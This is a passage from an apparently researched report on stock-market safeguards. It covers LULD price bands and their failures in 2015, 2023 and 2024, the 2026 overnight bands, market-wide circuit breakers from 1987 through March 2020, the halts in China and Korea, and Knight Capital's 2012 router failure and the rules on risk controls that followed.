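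The rules for reopening took longer to change. The exchanges filed a proposal on September 19, 2016, and the SEC approved it on January 19, 2017, almost 17 months after the event, in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017). Until then, other venues could resume trading after ten minutes even if the primary listing exchange had not reopened the stock. They now have to wait for the primary exchange, and no venue may resume trading until the stock has new price bands.

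The exchanges also agreed on a common way to run the auction. The starting price is the band that caused the pause, and the auction price may go at most 5 percent further in the same direction. In the $25 example, the first attempt could set a price no lower than about $22.56. If the sell orders can be matched only at a lower price, or if market orders would remain unfilled, the exchange waits another five minutes and allows a further 5 percent. It repeats this until the orders match. The processor publishes the starting price, the limits and the number of extensions so that potential buyers can see where they are needed.

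The reopening auction can now continue until it reaches a price that clears the waiting orders, which directly addresses the failure of 2015. A stock with heavy selling may stay closed for 10 or 15 minutes, and funds that hold it are then harder to value. The exchanges accepted this delay to get a better price, and it also gives people more time to respond.

In August 2015 the bands were also twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading as later in the morning. The SEC ended that doubling in its 2019 decision to make the plan permanent. All these changes are examples of rule-making control and came from a close study of one morning's disrupted trading. They came too late to help investors who had sold funds that day at a third below their value.

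### Missing and false prices

LULD relies on other systems for stock prices. Those systems failed twice while the market was calm.

On January 24, 2023, the NYSE did not hold opening auctions for many of its stocks. The exchange blamed a manual error in the setup of its disaster recovery system. When trading began at 9:30 a.m., the software treated the auctions as already complete. Orders that should have traded together at a single opening price went into the order book one after another.

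Shares of some of the largest US companies, including Walmart and McDonald's, jumped or dropped within the first minutes, and trading paused in dozens of stocks. The NYSE cancelled thousands of trades. The pauses limited the damage in these stocks, but the bands could not replace the missing auction, which normally supplies the day's first reference price.

The plan has fallback rules for a stock without an opening price. If the stock opens with quotes alone, the processor uses the previous close. If there is no opening price within five minutes, the processor uses the average of the trades in those minutes. The second rule works badly when early trades are at mistaken prices, because those prices enter the average and shift the bands toward them.

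On the morning of June 3, 2024, the data processor for NYSE-listed stocks sent out faulty price bands. Its operators said that new software might have caused the fault. Trading paused in around 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares had closed at about $627,000 on the previous trading day, but the public feed showed them at $185.10, a fall of more than 99.9 percent. Correct bands would have prevented a trade at that price.

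The automatic limit failed, and two overrides followed. The operators ended the problem by switching to a backup data center that still ran the older software, and the NYSE later cancelled the Berkshire trades made at the false prices.

A pause gives investors time to think, but this helps only if their information is reliable. During the pause in Berkshire, which lasted almost two hours, some investors saw the price of $185 and entered market orders to buy. When trading resumed, the shares were back above $600,000, and some of these orders filled at nearly $742,000. The brokerage Interactive Brokers took over many of the trades from its customers and lost about $48 million.

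Both failures began when routine work by people went wrong before trading opened, on a backup system in one case and a software update in the other. The automatic safeguard then acted on the result. The events of 2024 also exposed a weakness in the plan. Because every venue must obey the same bands, orders cannot move to a market without limits, but an error at the processor reaches every venue at once.

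### Price bands at night

When exchanges prepared to trade through the night, they had to decide how much of this system would work with few traders present. Some private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8 percent of all trading in the second quarter of 2026, according to a J.P. Morgan Asset Management analysis cited in ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The share was 0.1 percent in 2021.

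The exchanges filed a proposal for overnight rules on May 27, 2026. The SEC received no comments and approved it on August 5 in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The rules apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern time and differ from the daytime rules in almost every part.

| | Regular hours | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Average of the last five minutes | Closing price and last price at 7:45 p.m. |
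| Width for a $25 Tier 1 stock | 5% | 20% |
| Movement | Bands follow the price | Bands stay fixed all night |
| When the price reaches a band | Pause after 15 seconds | No automatic pause |
| Stop by decision of the exchange | Possible | Possible, and lasts until the session ends |
| Reopening | Auction after at least five minutes | None during the night |

The lower band is 20 percent below the lower of the two starting prices, and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher one. Suppose a stock closes at $25, the company reports good results, and the last trade before 7:45 p.m. is at $27. The overnight bands are then $20.00 and $32.40. Using both prices leaves room for the stock to move on news that arrives after the close and to return to the old price if the first reaction was wrong.

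Low-priced stocks get wider bands in percentage terms. For a stock that closed at $1 or more, each band must be at least $3 from the starting price, so a $10 stock can trade between $7 and $13, or 30 percent either way. Under this rule, a stock at $3 or less has effectively no lower limit, since $3 below its price is zero or less. The exchanges chose the minimum so that bands on low-priced stocks would not be only a few cents wide. These stocks, which are the most likely to pause during the day, therefore have the least protection against a fall at night.

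The bands are fixed partly because the data processors were busy with other upgrades. The exchanges therefore arranged for each primary listing exchange to calculate the bands once, before 9 p.m., and for the processors only to pass them on. Fixed bands cannot adjust to news. On a Sunday night, both starting prices date from Friday, so a stock could stay at a band for the whole session if something important happened over the weekend.

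A primary listing exchange can respond to this by declaring a regulatory halt under its own rules. The SEC notice gives it "the authority, but not the obligation" to do so after considering the company's news, the state of trading and other circumstances. The halted stock does not trade again before the overnight session ends at 4 a.m. The exchanges preferred to wait for the busier morning because they expect too few orders at night for a reopening auction to produce a good price.

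During the day, a program halts a stock after 15 seconds and tries to reopen it five minutes later. At night, venues only refuse trades beyond the bands, and officials use their judgment to decide whether to halt a stock altogether. That decision also has greater consequences at night, because an official who halts a stock at 9:30 p.m. prevents six and a half hours of trading, while one who waits may let investors trade at a price that no longer makes sense.

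The exchanges expected the bands to take effect rarely. They studied trading on Blue Ocean, a private overnight venue, and found that on an average night the bands would have affected no S&P 500 stocks, 0.6 exchange-traded products and 0.4 other stocks, which made up less than 0.1 percent of volume. Blue Ocean already rejected orders more than 20 percent from its own starting price, so the exchanges counted trades at least 18 percent away instead. Their estimate describes ordinary nights on a small venue and gives little idea of how many securities the bands would affect during a financial crisis in Asia.

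The bands also do not apply before the opening, from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m., or after the close, from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. Companies often publish results in these hours, and the exchanges did not want limits based on the previous day's prices to restrict how prices respond.

Nasdaq and NYSE Arca began overnight trading as planned at 9 p.m. on Sunday, December 6, 2026, according to MarketWatch's *How 23/5 stock trading is going* (2026), published the next day. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Exchanges Launch 23-Hour Trading, Five Days a Week* (2026) names Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X as the other three exchanges and confirms that the 20 percent bands are in use. At night, the exchanges also restrict market orders, a common cause of sudden price jumps.

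The start went smoothly, according to Reuters' *Wall Street extends the day, faces test of overnight liquidity* (2026), although US traders expected volumes to stay thin for some time. Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading said his firm had no plans to trade overnight, because large investors need to buy and sell hundreds of thousands of shares at a time. MarketWatch found that the overnight and early morning sessions together had less volume in S&P 500 stocks than the early morning sessions alone on the previous Thursday and Friday.

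The exchanges regard the overnight rules as a first phase. In 2027 they plan to propose bands that move with the price, as daytime bands do. The percentages may be lower and may differ between large and small stocks. The exchanges want the new rules in place by the fourth quarter of that year. Until then, a stock that reaches its band at night will stay there unless traders move the price back or the primary listing exchange decides to halt it.

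## Halts of the whole market

The whole market can decline for hours while nearly every stock stays inside its LULD bands. A separate rule covers such declines. When the Standard and Poor's 500 index falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below its previous close, whatever the cause, the exchanges stop trading in all US stocks at once. In March 2020, the pandemic caused the index to reach the first of these thresholds on four days, and trading stopped each time as planned.

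### From the 1987 crash to percentage thresholds

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent. Part of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which large investors used formulas to sell index futures as prices fell. In January 1988, a presidential task force under the investment banker Nicholas Brady reported that trading had broken down in places during the crash because the market had run out of buyers. The task force thought planning coordinated halts was far better than relying on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) quotes this passage and gives a history of the rule. The group consisted of the exchanges, FINRA and advisers from six investment and trading firms.

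The SEC approved the first thresholds for halting the whole market exactly a year after the 1987 crash. A fall of 250 points in the Dow stopped trading for one hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. These were falls of 12 and 19 percent at the time, but a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as an index rises. By January 1997, 250 points was less than 4 percent of the Dow, and the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points. They had already cut the halts to 30 minutes and one hour, because exchanges and brokers could by then process large order imbalances faster.

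Before 2020, the rule took effect on only one day. On October 27, 1997, after steep falls in Asia and Europe, the Dow was down 350 points at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. It resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow had lost another 200 points. This triggered a second halt, and because it was so late in the day, the market stayed closed until the next morning. On October 28, the Dow rose 337 points and made up about three-fifths of the loss.

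SEC staff concluded that the thresholds had been much too low. The first halt came after a fall of 4.5 percent, which the Dow had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff found little sign that the market was running out of buyers. The two thresholds were also close together. After the first halt, anyone who had to sell that day knew that a further fall of 200 points might end trading, which may have added to the selling when the market reopened. Connault (2020), writing about market-wide halts for the stock exchange IEX, quotes the later consensus that the 1997 halt was "needless at best".

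In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point thresholds with much larger percentage thresholds. These were still in force on May 6, 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent, which was not enough to halt trading.

| Approved or in force from | Index | First threshold | Second threshold | Third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow | 250 points (12%), one hour | 400 points (19%), two hours | None |
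| January 1997 | Dow | 350 points (5.4%), 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%), one hour | None |
| April 1998 | Dow | 10%, one hour | 20%, two hours | 30%, rest of the day |
| May 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20%, rest of the day |

The halts of 1998 were shorter in the early afternoon, and after 2:30 p.m. a fall of 10 percent no longer stopped trading.

### The 7, 13 and 20 percent rule

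The SEC approved the current rule on May 31, 2012, the same day as LULD. It replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500, which the E-mini and SPY also track, so stock and futures exchanges can coordinate their halts more easily. The first two thresholds now apply until 3:25 p.m. The Flash Crash reached its worst point at about 2:45. If a 7 percent threshold had been in force then, all stocks would probably have stopped trading before Accenture fell to one cent.

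The following example uses invented numbers for a day after the S&P 500 closed at 5,000. The thresholds are then 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

| Time | Index | Fall from previous close | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:40 a.m. | 4,650 | 7% | All trading stops until 10:55 |
| 11:20 a.m. | 4,700 | 6% | Trading continues |
| 11:45 a.m. | 4,640 | 7.2% | Trading continues, because each threshold works only once a day |
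| 2:05 p.m. | 4,350 | 13% | All trading stops until 2:20 |
| 3:40 p.m. | 4,000 | 20% | All trading stops for the rest of the day |

If the index had first reached 4,350 at 3:26 p.m., trading would have continued. A 15-minute halt that late would leave less than 20 minutes to reopen thousands of stocks before the closing auctions. Only the 20 percent threshold remains in force until the close.

The thresholds reset each morning based on the previous day's close, so the rule slows a decline but doesn't limit its total size. If the index falls 20% in one day, from 5,000 to 4,000, the next day's first threshold is 3,720. The market could therefore lose more than a quarter of its value in two days before the second day's first halt.

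The process is automatic in the stock market. From 9:30 a.m., the company that runs the S&P 500 calculates the index's value once a second and sends it to a data processor, which compares it with the day's thresholds. When the index reaches a threshold, the processor alerts the exchanges, and each primary listing exchange sends a halt message for every stock it lists. The other venues then stop trading those stocks, and the options exchanges stop trading as well. After 15 minutes, the primary listing exchanges hold reopening auctions, and the other venues wait for those auctions, as they do after an LULD pause.

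CME staff stop trading in stock index futures by hand when the stock market halts. CME does not subscribe to the stock market's public data feeds, so they learn of the halt on a conference call with the NYSE and other exchanges. They do not need to judge whether the halt is a good idea, because the rule already determines when trading must stop.

### China's four-day experiment

China's exchanges introduced a rule similar to the 2012 version of the US rule in January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. The US version had not yet stopped trading by then. A move of 5 percent in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes. A move of 7 percent closed the market for the day.

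On Monday, January 4, the first trading day of the year, the index was down 5 percent shortly after 1 p.m., and trading stopped. Within minutes of reopening, the loss reached 7 percent, and the market closed almost an hour and a half early. On Thursday, January 7, the index had lost 5 percent by 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening. The loss reached 7 percent about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed before 10 a.m. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days.

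The regulator blamed a magnet effect, meaning that prices fell faster because traders expected the halt. Whatever the size of that effect, the design repeated the mistake of 1997. In both cases the thresholds were less than 3 percentage points apart and the second one ended the day's trading, so an investor who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The US thresholds of 7 and 13 percent are 6 points apart, and the second brings only another 15-minute halt. A subcommittee advising the SEC nevertheless cited China's experience later in 2016 when it recommended raising the first US threshold back to 10 percent, but the threshold stayed at 7.

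Chinese stocks rose the day after the suspension, but this does not prove that the rule had caused the falls. The regulator had also announced new limits on share sales by large shareholders, which may have reassured investors. The Chinese regulator withdrew its failed safeguard in one evening, while US exchanges and the SEC took almost 17 months to change the reopening rules that had failed in August 2015.

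Individual investors did most of the trading in China at the time. Many of the sellers on January 4 and 7 were people who had chosen to sell, and the halts stopped them just as they would have stopped a faulty program.

### Four halts in ten days

The 2012 version of the US rule stopped trading for the first time on Monday, March 9, 2020. Over the weekend, the news about COVID-19 had worsened and oil prices had collapsed after Saudi Arabia announced plans to pump more. By March 18, there had been three more halts. The MWCB Working Group's report gives the times and losses.

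| Date | Halt began | Time since the opening | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 4 minutes 13 seconds | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 5 minutes 44 seconds | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 1 second | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 3 hours 26 minutes | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On all four days, the index later fell below the level at which trading had stopped. On March 9 it recovered to a loss of 5.5 percent and then fell again. On March 12 it rose for a while after the halt but ended near its low. On March 16 trading resumed at lower prices, and the index partly recovered before falling again in the last 35 minutes, after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August. The index closed above the level of the halt only on March 18, when it kept falling after trading resumed but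 rallied late in the day.

The market-wide halts in March 2020 did not stop the decline, and there was little reason to expect them to. A halt can help when prices have fallen because buyers are briefly absent, as happened in the E-mini in 2010. In March 2020, however, investors were selling because they expected the economy to shrink, and a 15-minute halt did not change that expectation.

Almost no large stocks were in a single-stock pause when the whole market halted. Three S&P 500 stocks were in an LULD pause when the market stopped on March 9, none on March 12 and one on March 18. On March 16 the market stopped too soon for any pause to begin. Nearly every large stock had fallen without staying at a price band long enough to trigger a pause.

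### Why the first halt came four minutes late

The March 9 halt could have come as soon as regular trading opened. Connault found that SPY had been trading more than 7 percent below its previous close since about 9:10 a.m., before the open. But the S&P 500 showed a loss of only 3.6 percent one second after the open and did not reach 7 percent for another four minutes.

The index was slow because it uses each stock's previous closing price until that stock's first regular trade of the day. If stocks making up half the index have opened 8 percent lower and the other half have not opened, the index shows a loss of only 4 percent, even though every stock may be worth 8 percent less.

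People take part in the NYSE's opening, and this delayed the automatic halt. Nasdaq's opening auction is fully electronic, and all 135 S&P 500 stocks listed there had traded within two seconds. At the NYSE, only 200 of 369 had traded by 9:30:03, and Yum! Brands did not trade until 9:51:33, after the halt had ended.

The delay did little obvious harm on March 9, but it is a weakness of a rule that relies on one number. Fast traders who watched SPY and the futures knew the market had passed the threshold before anyone who followed the official index did.

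### Fifteen minutes without trading

Once the index had fallen 7 percent, more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading. A few trades still went through because the halt messages took time to travel. Connault found that NYSE Arca matched an order for 100 shares of eBay more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, eBay's primary exchange, had stopped. The options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades that they had received after the halts began.

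The futures market took longer to stop. On each of the four days, the NYSE opened the conference call before the index had fallen 7 percent and kept it open until every stock had resumed trading. CME staff were listening and stopped their market by hand, but this took about a minute. Traders bought and sold about 4,400 contracts in those minutes, and CME let the trades stand. A minute is quick for people who have to hear an announcement and act on it, but in the Flash Crash the E-mini fell its last 6 points in five milliseconds.

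As in an LULD pause, the primary exchange keeps collecting orders during a halt without matching them, so bids can be higher than offers. Shortly before trading resumed on March 9, someone was bidding $205 for QQQ, a large fund that tracks a Nasdaq index, while someone else was offering it at $187. In normal trading the two orders would have matched immediately, but during the halt they had to wait for the reopening auction, where buy and sell orders balanced at around $193.

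During the halt, the public data feed showed almost nothing, because there were no trades and no national best quotes to publish. But firms that paid for the exchanges' direct feeds could watch orders arrive and see where the auction price was heading.

The first halts, which the SEC approved in 1988, were meant to give people time to learn what was happening and respond. Programs now send most of the orders, and, as Connault points out, a computer does not need 15 minutes to take part in an auction, although a person might. In the records of March 9, many orders sometimes disappeared together for no visible reason, possibly because someone at a trading firm had intervened. Connault could not confirm this from the data and left the question to traders.

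### What the exchanges changed

In September 2020 the SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA to study the four halts. The MWCB Working Group reported in March 2021 that the mechanism had worked as intended and that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quotes soon became steadier.

The first of these findings is solid, because the exchanges' records show when each stock stopped and resumed trading. The calming effect is harder to establish, because quotes usually settle after the first minutes of the day anyway, three of the halts came in the first six minutes, and there was no similar day without a halt for comparison. The group's members also administer the rule or trade under it.

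The group made four recommendations:

- The exchanges should make the rule permanent without changing it. Until then it had been a pilot. The SEC approved this in March 2022.
- An independent company should be able to calculate the S&P 500 as a backup. The index provider had three data centers, but all belonged to the same company, and a fault there could prevent a halt or cause a false one.
- All markets should reduce the number of trades that they report after a halt begins.
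- Important trading firms should take part in at least one test of the halts each year and confirm that their systems can handle the messages and send orders afterwards.

The group also considered using the E-mini or SPY as the trigger, which would have avoided the slow start of March 9. It rejected this because a single large order can briefly distort the price of one product. On December 21, 2020, SPY jumped from about $365 to more than $378 and fell back in less than a second. An index of 500 stocks reacts more slowly but is much harder to move by accident.

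Some members of the group at first doubted that a halt made sense so soon after the opening. The group considered starting the rule at 9:45 a.m. or setting a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes. It rejected both options because the first minutes are often the most volatile, bad news could break just before 9:30, and traders knew the existing rule well after four halts in ten days.

CME had already raised its limit on overnight falls in the E-mini from 5 percent to 7 percent in October 2020. Before three of the four halts, the E-mini had fallen the full 5 percent overnight, and traders could not see how much lower the price would have gone. With the higher limit, the futures price can now show before the opening whether stocks are likely to reach their first threshold. Index futures also resume trading ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before stocks, and their prices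 give investors some guidance for the reopening auctions.

### South Korea and the United States in 2026

Falls of 7 percent are rare in the United States. The working group counted 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 had lost that much at its low for the day. In South Korea, market-wide halts became almost routine in 2026.

The Korean rule stops trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, the main share index, has been at least 8 percent below its previous close for one minute. The one-minute requirement prevents a halt after a price error or a very brief crash, whereas in the US a single reading of the index is enough. After the halt, orders trade at a single price for another ten minutes. Further thresholds apply at 15 and 20 percent, and the last one ends trading for the day, as NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (2026) explains.

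Korea introduced the rule in December 1998, and it stopped the main market only six times before 2026. According to 문 (2026), in *“4% 떨어진 건 일도 아냐” 밥 먹듯 사이드카*, those halts came mostly during global shocks, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the start of the pandemic. Nine more halts occurred in 2026 by July 29. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported the tenth on November 6.

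The KOSPI kept falling after the first of two halts in late July but partly recovered after the second. On July 28 trading stopped at 10:13 a.m. with the index down 8 percent, and the index closed 10.84 percent lower, its fourth-largest percentage loss ever, according to NewsTomato's *코스피·코스닥, 또 동반 서킷브레이커…이틀째 거래 중단* (2026). The next day trading stopped again after a fall of 8 percent, and the index closed 6 percent down. The KOSPI lost about 16 percent over the two days without reaching the second threshold, because each day's fall was measured from the previous close.

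Korean newspapers gave ordinary reasons for the selling. The Korea Times' *KRX issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) linked the June 8 halt to losses on Wall Street and a strong US jobs report that raised fears of tighter monetary policy. The paper's *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) attributed the June 26 selling to investors taking profits in large technology companies. In July, The Korea Times cited new strikes between the United States and Iran for one halt and doubts about spending on artificial intelligence for another. Journalists wrote these explanations within minutes of each halt and had no records of who was selling. Programs probably sent many of the orders, but in each case there was news that could have led people to sell, and none of these reports mentions a technical fault.

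The tenth halt began with a sharp fall in US technology shares on November 5, when investors feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. The US market remained open because the S&P 500, the only index that can trigger a US halt, fell less than the 7 percent threshold. When trading began in Seoul a few hours later, the KOSPI fell more than 8 percent, and the exchange stopped trading at 9:03 a.m. Shares of the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which make up a large part of the index, fell about 10 percent that day.

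Korea also has a milder safeguard, known as a sidecar, that applies only to program trading, in which computers send orders for many stocks at once. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) describes the version for falling markets, which stops program trading for five minutes if futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large companies, are down at least 5 percent for one minute. The exchange used it on November 23, for the second trading day in a row.

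Sidecars also apply to rising markets. EconoTimes' *KOSDAQ Sidecar Halts Program Trading as South Korean Shares Rally* (2026) reported a five-minute stop on December 4, when the KOSDAQ, the country's second share index, gained 8 percent. In the main market, the exchange had used sidecars 43 times that year by July 29, 2026, 23 times during falls and 20 during rises. The sidecar restricts automated trading more directly than any market-wide halt, but it too depends only on price, and it stops sound programs along with faulty ones.

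## Knight Capital and the controls on trading firms

Unlike a trading halt, a control inside a trading firm can stop one faulty program while everyone else keeps trading. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital had such controls on several systems, but not on the output of the router that sent its orders to the exchanges. A fault in that router produced about four million unintended trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Senior employees saw the firm's positions growing from the time the market opened, and one of the firm's attempts to fix the fault caused it to spread.

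### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight handled orders for other brokers and traded for itself, which together made up about ten percent of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for different venues. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

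SMARS contained old code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter added up the shares already bought or sold and stopped the function once the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if it ran.

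This did no harm for seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1, 2012, and Knight wrote new code for it. The programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete the Power Peg code so that the flag would switch on the new function instead.

SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg.

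On August 1, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which sent small orders one after another without counting what it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

The faulty code made more than four million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. That is nearly 19,000 trades per order, or about 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

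### The response inside the firm

Knight could have found the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. Between 8:01 and the opening, an internal system responded to orders for pre-market trading by sending a group of employees 97 automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them as they arrived. Power Peg was the faulty code, but Knight had stopped using it nine years earlier, so the name may not have meant much to anyone who did read them. Nobody used the e-mails to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

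When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in Knight's 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, which Knight would have passed in about a second at that morning's average pace. But the firm had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders.

The employees were watching a program called PMON, which showed positions only after the trades were made. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person at the screen had to remember them. In heavy trading, its figures were late and inaccurate. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, so the employees could see that something was wrong but could not quickly tell which system was causing it.

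Knight had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, which searched for the fault while the router kept trading. Undoing a new release is a common response when trouble starts on its first day, and in one attempt at a fix the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. These servers still had Power Peg on them, and without the new code the flag activated it there too, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

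Knight's employees tried to override the software. They had authority over it and far more time than anyone had in the fastest seconds of the Flash Crash, but they failed because they misdiagnosed the problem. Disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to do that.

Disconnecting leaves customers' genuine orders unfilled, so an employee without written guidance may hesitate to do it. Hesitation was expensive at Knight, which lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted and still had to tell its clients to send their orders elsewhere that day.

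### Why trading pauses did little

Reuters reporters Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak wrote that day in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that trading pauses took effect in only five stocks. Knight was trading 154 stocks, but the LULD price bands were not yet in force, and the temporary pauses that preceded them did not apply in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, a third of the time the fault lasted.

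The pauses also reacted only to price, whereas Knight's error was in the number of orders. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading volume and contributed to price moves of over 5 percent. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10 percent. Even these larger moves did not necessarily trigger a pause, because the stopgap rule measured price changes over five minutes and by 2012 required a move of at least 30 percent for most smaller companies' stocks.

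In September 2012, an Industry Working Group (2012) of exchanges, brokers and investment firms wrote to the SEC about the failure. The group found it unusual that prices "did not dislocate significantly" despite the enormous volume, so the pauses did not stop the trading before it had done serious harm. But in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, listed the pauses among the measures adopted after the Flash Crash that she said had helped to limit the damage.

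These judgments concern different kinds of damage. Pauses in five stocks may have spared other investors some bad prices, but they did not stop the router from trading the rest. LULD's price bands might have prevented a jump like Wizzard Software's, from a $3.50 close the day before to $14.76, but they also would not have stopped a program from buying a large company's shares all morning at prices close to the last trade.

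Many people on the New York Stock Exchange floor knew the trades were coming from Knight, and exchange officials questioned the firm's traders there. The exchange later cancelled trades in six stocks. WatersTechnology's *SEC Outlines Tech Roundtable Agenda* reports that the SEC refused to reverse the rest, so Knight had to keep them.

### The rule that Knight had already broken

The SEC proposed its market access rule in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, and adopted it that November. Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 14, 2011, and with the rest from November 30. The whole rule had been in force for eight months when Knight's router failed.

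In 2010, the SEC was mainly concerned about naked access, in which a broker let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. But its market access rule also covers a broker's own trading. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (SEC, 2010) gives the example of a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If no one noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Twenty-one months later, Knight's router failed in much the same way and ran more than 20 times as long.

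The rule requires brokers to have controls that check orders before they reach the market, and to review those controls regularly. Knight fell short of each of the rule's main requirements.

| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would take the firm past a set amount of capital | No firm-wide limit that could stop orders |
| Block orders of the wrong price or size, and duplicates | Checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but no adequate check on what it sent out |
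| Keep a written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
| Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews that did not consider a fault in SMARS |
| Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

SMARS lacked a simple check that compared the orders going in with those coming out. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router had already bought 1,000, the check would have blocked the next order. Knight did have a price cap, which stopped orders from trading more than 9.5 percent away from the best national quote. The cap did not apply to the 212 orders because customers had sent them before the opening. Even if it had applied, it would have been of limited use, since most of the faulty orders were probably at ordinary prices.

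Knight was capable of building an automatic shutdown. One of its trading groups had strategies that stopped automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit. The firm had not done the same for its router, SMARS, partly because its compliance staff had mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The staff did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

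Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in an accident in October 2011. The firm ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery system using made-up data, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks kept using that data to quote prices. Knight then added a check for test data and changed when the desk's system could quote, but it did not review whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

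The chief executive's March 2012 certificate was only as reliable as the reviews it was based on. Eight senior employees had already signed similar statements, and all believed that Knight complied. The wording about "processes" was a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice. The SEC treated it as a violation, but the correct wording would not have stopped any orders. The certificate makes a person answerable for the controls each year, and its value depends on whether that person asks what could fail.

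Knight paid a $12 million penalty, the first that the SEC (2013) imposed under the rule, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It had already lost about 38 times as much in the market. On August 6, 2012, investors put $400 million into the firm in exchange for stock convertible into about 267 million shares. When it announced the deal, Knight Capital Group (2012) said that its ability to continue would otherwise have been in danger. The firm lost $764.3 million in the third quarter, including a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). In July 2013 it merged with the trading firm GETCO.

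A loss of that size gives other firms a strong reason to check their routers. The rule is less certain to make them set useful limits, because it contains no dollar amounts. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leaves the choice to each broker's business judgment, although the broker must be able to explain it. A broker can therefore have every required check but set thresholds that almost never take effect. The SEC later found that Merrill Lynch, whose mistaken orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, had set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective" (quoted by Lofchie in *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations*).

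### Kill switches and the rules that followed

After Knight's failure, exchanges and regulators added several controls. Some stop trading at a threshold, some let a person stop it, and others only require people to look after their systems.

| Control | Who has it | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq kill switch for stocks, 2014 | Firms that choose it | A threshold that the firm sets |
| Nasdaq kill switch for options, 2015 | Firms that choose it | A message from the firm |
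| New York Stock Exchange risk limits, 2020 | Firms that choose them | A threshold that the firm or its clearing firm sets |
| Regulation SCI, 2014 | Exchanges and other central systems | No trading threshold; people must test, repair and report |
| European kill function, 2018 | Firms that trade by algorithm | A decision by the firm |
| European limit on repeated executions, 2018 | Firms that trade by algorithm | A threshold; a person must switch the system back on |
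| US futures risk principles, 2020 | Futures exchanges | Thresholds that the exchange sets, under rules it writes |

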